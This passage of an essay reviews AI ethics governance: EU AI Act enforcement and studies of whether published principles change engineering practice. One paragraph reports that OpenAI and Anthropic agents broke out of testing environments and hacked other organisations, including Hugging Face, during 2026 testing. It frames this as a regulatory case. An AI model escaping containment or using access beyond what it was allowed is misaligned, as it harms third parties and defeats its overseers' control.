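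Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, though someone who thought it too weak could object to the delay just as strongly. The claim that Brussels only gained time is a little unfair, because the Omnibus also softened the literacy duty and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

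### Global guidelines without a global enforcer

Participants in the corporate discussions noted that guidelines need to be implemented globally, but no global authority exists to enforce them. Bryson gives a reason to expect this to last. Neighbours share air, water and security, so territorial governments will always exist, whereas a digital service can dominate markets worldwide.

The closest thing to an enforcer in late 2026 is a regional body, the European Commission. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It describes that year as a period of technical dialogue, in which the AI Office discussed with developers how to assess and reduce the risks of the most advanced models. Most of the relevant developers also signed a voluntary code of practice.

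Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, fines are a serious threat to American companies too.

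Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, may provide the first test. In the summer of 2026, their AI agents broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, was still assessing the replies in early December, and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The legal position is uncertain because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

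The Commission questioned the companies, as Bryson's argument would require. But the companies apparently did not intend the break-ins, so a record of human intentions would explain only part of what went wrong. An investigator would also need to know why the agents chose those actions, and whoever has to prevent more break-ins will need to change how the agents choose.

Regulators also need staff to use their legal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

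International monitoring of governments is gentler, since the OECD and UNESCO can compare what countries do but cannot fine a company or compel a government to change its laws. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and opened an online observatory of national AI policies in 2020, so part of what the participants wanted already existed when they met. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, and UNESCO has since helped governments assess how ready they are to apply it.

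## Whether published principles change how AI is built

When the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab announced its panel in April 2021, it said that despite hundreds of sets of principles "we have limited evidence of their impact in practice". By then, researchers had been arguing for about two years over why principles had so little visible effect on engineering, in what is called the principles-to-practice debate. Some thought that engineers lacked methods for applying principles. Others thought that engineers and their employers lacked a reason to apply them, because ignoring a principle had no consequences for them. Better tools would remedy the first problem, but if the second view is right, even good tools will go unused until a law, a profession or an employer requires them.

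### The case that engineers lacked methods

Critics often complain that principles are too vague to help engineers. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) reply in *Ethics as a service* that nobody criticises a country's constitution for failing to regulate medical appliances. Countries pass detailed laws for that, and software teams likewise need something more specific than "be fair", such as a list of questions to ask during design or a program that checks a dataset for bias. Morley and colleagues think AI developers can turn abstract principles into working procedures because medicine and scientific research have done so.

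In an earlier review, they had found many AI ethics tools, but most were hard to use, and there was little evidence that any made a difference. A team can choose the tool whose definition of fairness its product already satisfies. A tool that detects bias in a dataset may offer little help in correcting it. Teams also tend to run a tool once, for compliance, and then forget it, although a system can cause new problems after release.

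The proposal, Ethics as a Service, borrows from cloud computing, where customers can rent finished programs, bare infrastructure, or a platform for building their own software. It follows the platform model. An independent board writes an ethical code with the people a company's products may affect, approves a list of tools, sets a procedure and audits the company. The company's engineers decide what each principle means for their product, choose tools from the list and publish their reasons. This keeps the company from evaluating itself and leaves decisions that require knowledge of the product to its engineers.

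The division of labour is sensible, but it is voluntary, so a company that only wants to appear ethical can decline. Morley and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knew whether it would work. Digital Catapult, a London organisation that supports start-ups, was trying out part of the scheme. Three of the six authors worked there and a fourth chaired its ethics board, so the scheme's inventors were closely involved in its first trial.

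### The case that they lacked duties and sanctions

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, starts from the observation that many sets of AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. In medicine, he argues, the principles have influence because of what surrounds them:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a formal duty to act in the patient's interest.
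- The profession has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and has often revised its standards after scandals.
- Hospitals and professional bodies have tested ways of applying principles to particular cases.
- Courts can compensate patients for negligence, and medical boards can end a doctor's career.

AI development lacks all four. Developers' main legal duty is to shareholders, and they may never learn whom their systems have harmed. A professional body can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but the member can usually keep working, because few countries require a licence to write software.

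Mittelstadt's list includes the lack of methods, and he agrees with Morley and colleagues that engineers need them, but he doubts they would be enough. Consulting the public or placing an ethicist in the team costs money, and researchers had mostly tried such methods in universities, where nobody had to make a profit. A commercial team would probably drop them when they got in the way. Mittelstadt therefore suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and examining companies' business models as well as the conduct of individuals.

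He thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term. This was too pessimistic, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act less than two years later. But the Act places its duties on organisations and does not make AI development a licensed profession, so much of the contrast with medicine remains.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because people can agree on a word while wanting incompatible things. For example, one set of principles promises to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, yet computing that benefits people also produces carbon emissions that harm other animals. They are isolated because technology companies and computer science degrees largely ignore ethics. To show that they are toothless, Munn cites the external council that Google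 announced in 2019, which would have reviewed the company's projects against its AI principles but would have had no power to stop any of them.

Munn also argues that principles do harm by using up money and expertise that could go to better work. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Munn gives no figures, and the people who write principles might not otherwise have done anything more useful.

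The better work Munn has in mind includes auditing backed by enforcement. One of the examples, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), describes a procedure for companies. Before a release, employees who did not build the system check it and treat any failure to meet the company's declared AI principles as a risk. Such an audit needs principles to check against, so Munn's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the title of Munn's paper does. It shows that principles are useless on their own, which neither Mittelstadt nor Morley and colleagues would dispute.

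### Where the symposium stood

The symposium's programme reflected both diagnoses. Its research agenda covered formal verification and techniques for trade-offs, in line with the view that methods were missing. The policy agenda covered certification and regulation, which was closer to the view of Mittelstadt and Munn. The corporate agenda fell in between, because it included both development tools, which give engineers a method, and governance, which gives someone the authority to insist on it.

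Slavkovik wrote in AIhub that implementing AI ethics requires "a network of systems, tools, policies, regulations and good will". The organisers had asked in their call how to ensure that developers act ethically. Mittelstadt wanted to do this through licensing, but Slavkovik's account mentions no proposal to license anyone.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on whether the code affects decisions. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based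 on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. All then responded to 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure.

The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to responses to any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars kept their emissions within legal limits only when their software detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) would have written the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%).

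With groups of about fifty, however, the experiment could detect only large effects, and it would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague commitment rather than with no mention of ethics. It measured what people thought they would do after one reading. The researchers never observed anyone at work, though Munn cites the experiment as evidence that developers "did not alter their established ways of working".

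The result is roughly what Mittelstadt would predict. He cites a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour in which having a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct unless the organisation made it part of its culture and actively enforced it. The imaginary company claimed its code was part of its culture but did nothing to enforce it.

Knowledge of a real case may have mattered more than the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. This is weak evidence, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but it fits Mittelstadt's observation that doctors reason from precedents more often than from high-level principles.

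### Developers at work and in the classroom

In *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson interviewed eight people in Finland who were building three healthcare prototypes: a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a speech-based diagnostic tool and an indoor navigation tool. None of the teams had discussed how its system might affect people, and the developers worried only about physical harm. One conceded that the marginalisation tool might misdirect a region's funds, "but no one is going to die because of it". The diagnostic tool could influence whether someone learned of a memory illness, but its developers thought it was enough to tell users that the tool did not make the formal diagnosis.

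Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that developers had ethical concerns but lacked the means to act on them. Their evidence suggests at least as strongly that developers lacked incentives. The team with a formal requirement for transparency used algorithms it understood thoroughly. The two teams without one relied on components from other companies whose workings they could not see, although the developers of the diagnostic tool recognised that transparency might matter. Developers also took care over data security, which laws and company procedures covered, and over avoiding programming errors, which they saw as a matter of professional pride. Vakkuri and colleagues themselves write that other concerns go unaddressed "for business reasons".

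Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this was. The researchers also set out to study projects in which nobody had formally considered ethics, so their study provides no evidence about companies that do consider it formally.

In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) required five teams of four or five undergraduates at the University of Jyväskylä to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step procedure from business ethics for working through a dilemma and justifying the decision. The teams used it while designing a futuristic product during a ten-week course, and the researchers interviewed each team afterwards.

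The students disliked the nine-step method. One team called it a burden that they remembered only after they had designed something. They found it more useful to talk the issues over and then fit the result into its steps for their report. But they did have those conversations, and they recorded their decisions and reasons. One team, worried about misuse of its vehicle, decided to register the owner biometrically so that nobody else could use it. The method did not help the teams work out who would be accountable if something went wrong, and some left that to the user.

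The study had no comparison group, so another compulsory exercise might have done as much, as Vakkuri and Kemell acknowledge. They also conclude that commitment to such a method disappears once the outside pressure does. That is plausible, since no team had come to value the method for its own sake, but the researchers did not follow the students into later projects. A course also cannot show what happens when a manager has to pay for the hours the discussions take.

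The largest of the interview studies took place at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed 21 scientists and engineers the Australian government's eight voluntary AI principles and asked how the three or four most relevant ones had come up in their work. Interviewees discussed privacy and security most. One described a lengthy privacy assessment that led the team to build in controls, and another described checking a large amount of data to make sure no frame contained a person. Well-being remained a general aim that nobody could verify. A researcher forecasting grass yields felt good about helping the environment but described no test of whether the project helped it.

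The interviews confirm one of the faults Morley and colleagues had found in the tools, because staff generally assessed risks once and did not return to them, even though some AI systems keep learning. When principles conflicted in one health project, the team chose a slightly less accurate model because its reasoning was easier to explain. Often, though, staff simply favoured one principle over another, without bringing the people concerned together to weigh them.

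This study shows how practitioners interpret principles, but not whether the principles changed their work. The interviewers supplied the list of principles, and nobody knows how the same people would have worked without it. The interviewees all came from one public agency and were either volunteers or colleagues the volunteers recommended. A company trying to release a product before a competitor may behave worse.

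Privacy fared better than most other principles in both Finland and Australia. Data protection law already backed it, and Mittelstadt names that law as an exception to the general lack of accountability. This is the best evidence in these studies for the view that a lack of enforcement held the other principles back. That evidence is not decisive, because privacy also had usable tools, such as the impact assessment at CSIRO. The two explanations are connected, since a legal duty gives a company a reason to develop tools and make its staff use them.

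### What a shelved release would show

The latest of these studies appeared two years before the AI Act came into force, and none shows how a team building a diagnostic tool works in 2026. Interviewing similar teams again, now that some have legal duties, would be a direct way to find out whether the pattern has changed.

Release decisions would be another kind of evidence. For example, a company with a written standard for how its models must behave might shelve a new model shortly before release because it falls short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

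This would be close to what Raji and colleagues proposed, an internal check against the company's own standards before release. The company would have a way to detect the failure and someone with the authority to act on it, whereas Google's council would have lacked that authority. One such case would refute the claim that a company's standards can never stop a product.

If a company shelved a model that failed its published standard, that one case would not show how often published principles change how AI is built. The press is more likely to report a shelved model than one that passed because someone interpreted the standard generously. The case also would not show that the standard caused the decision. The company might have held the model back without it, because customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and the European Commission can now fine the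 developers of general-purpose models.

The commercial consequences of the decision would also matter a great deal. A standard that delays a product by a month or so has not been tested under much commercial pressure. A company that sets and applies the standard itself also has the conflict of interest that Morley and colleagues see in internal audits.

Outsiders could judge such a standard better if the company published its pass marks before testing each model, then published the results for every model it tested, whether or not it released them.
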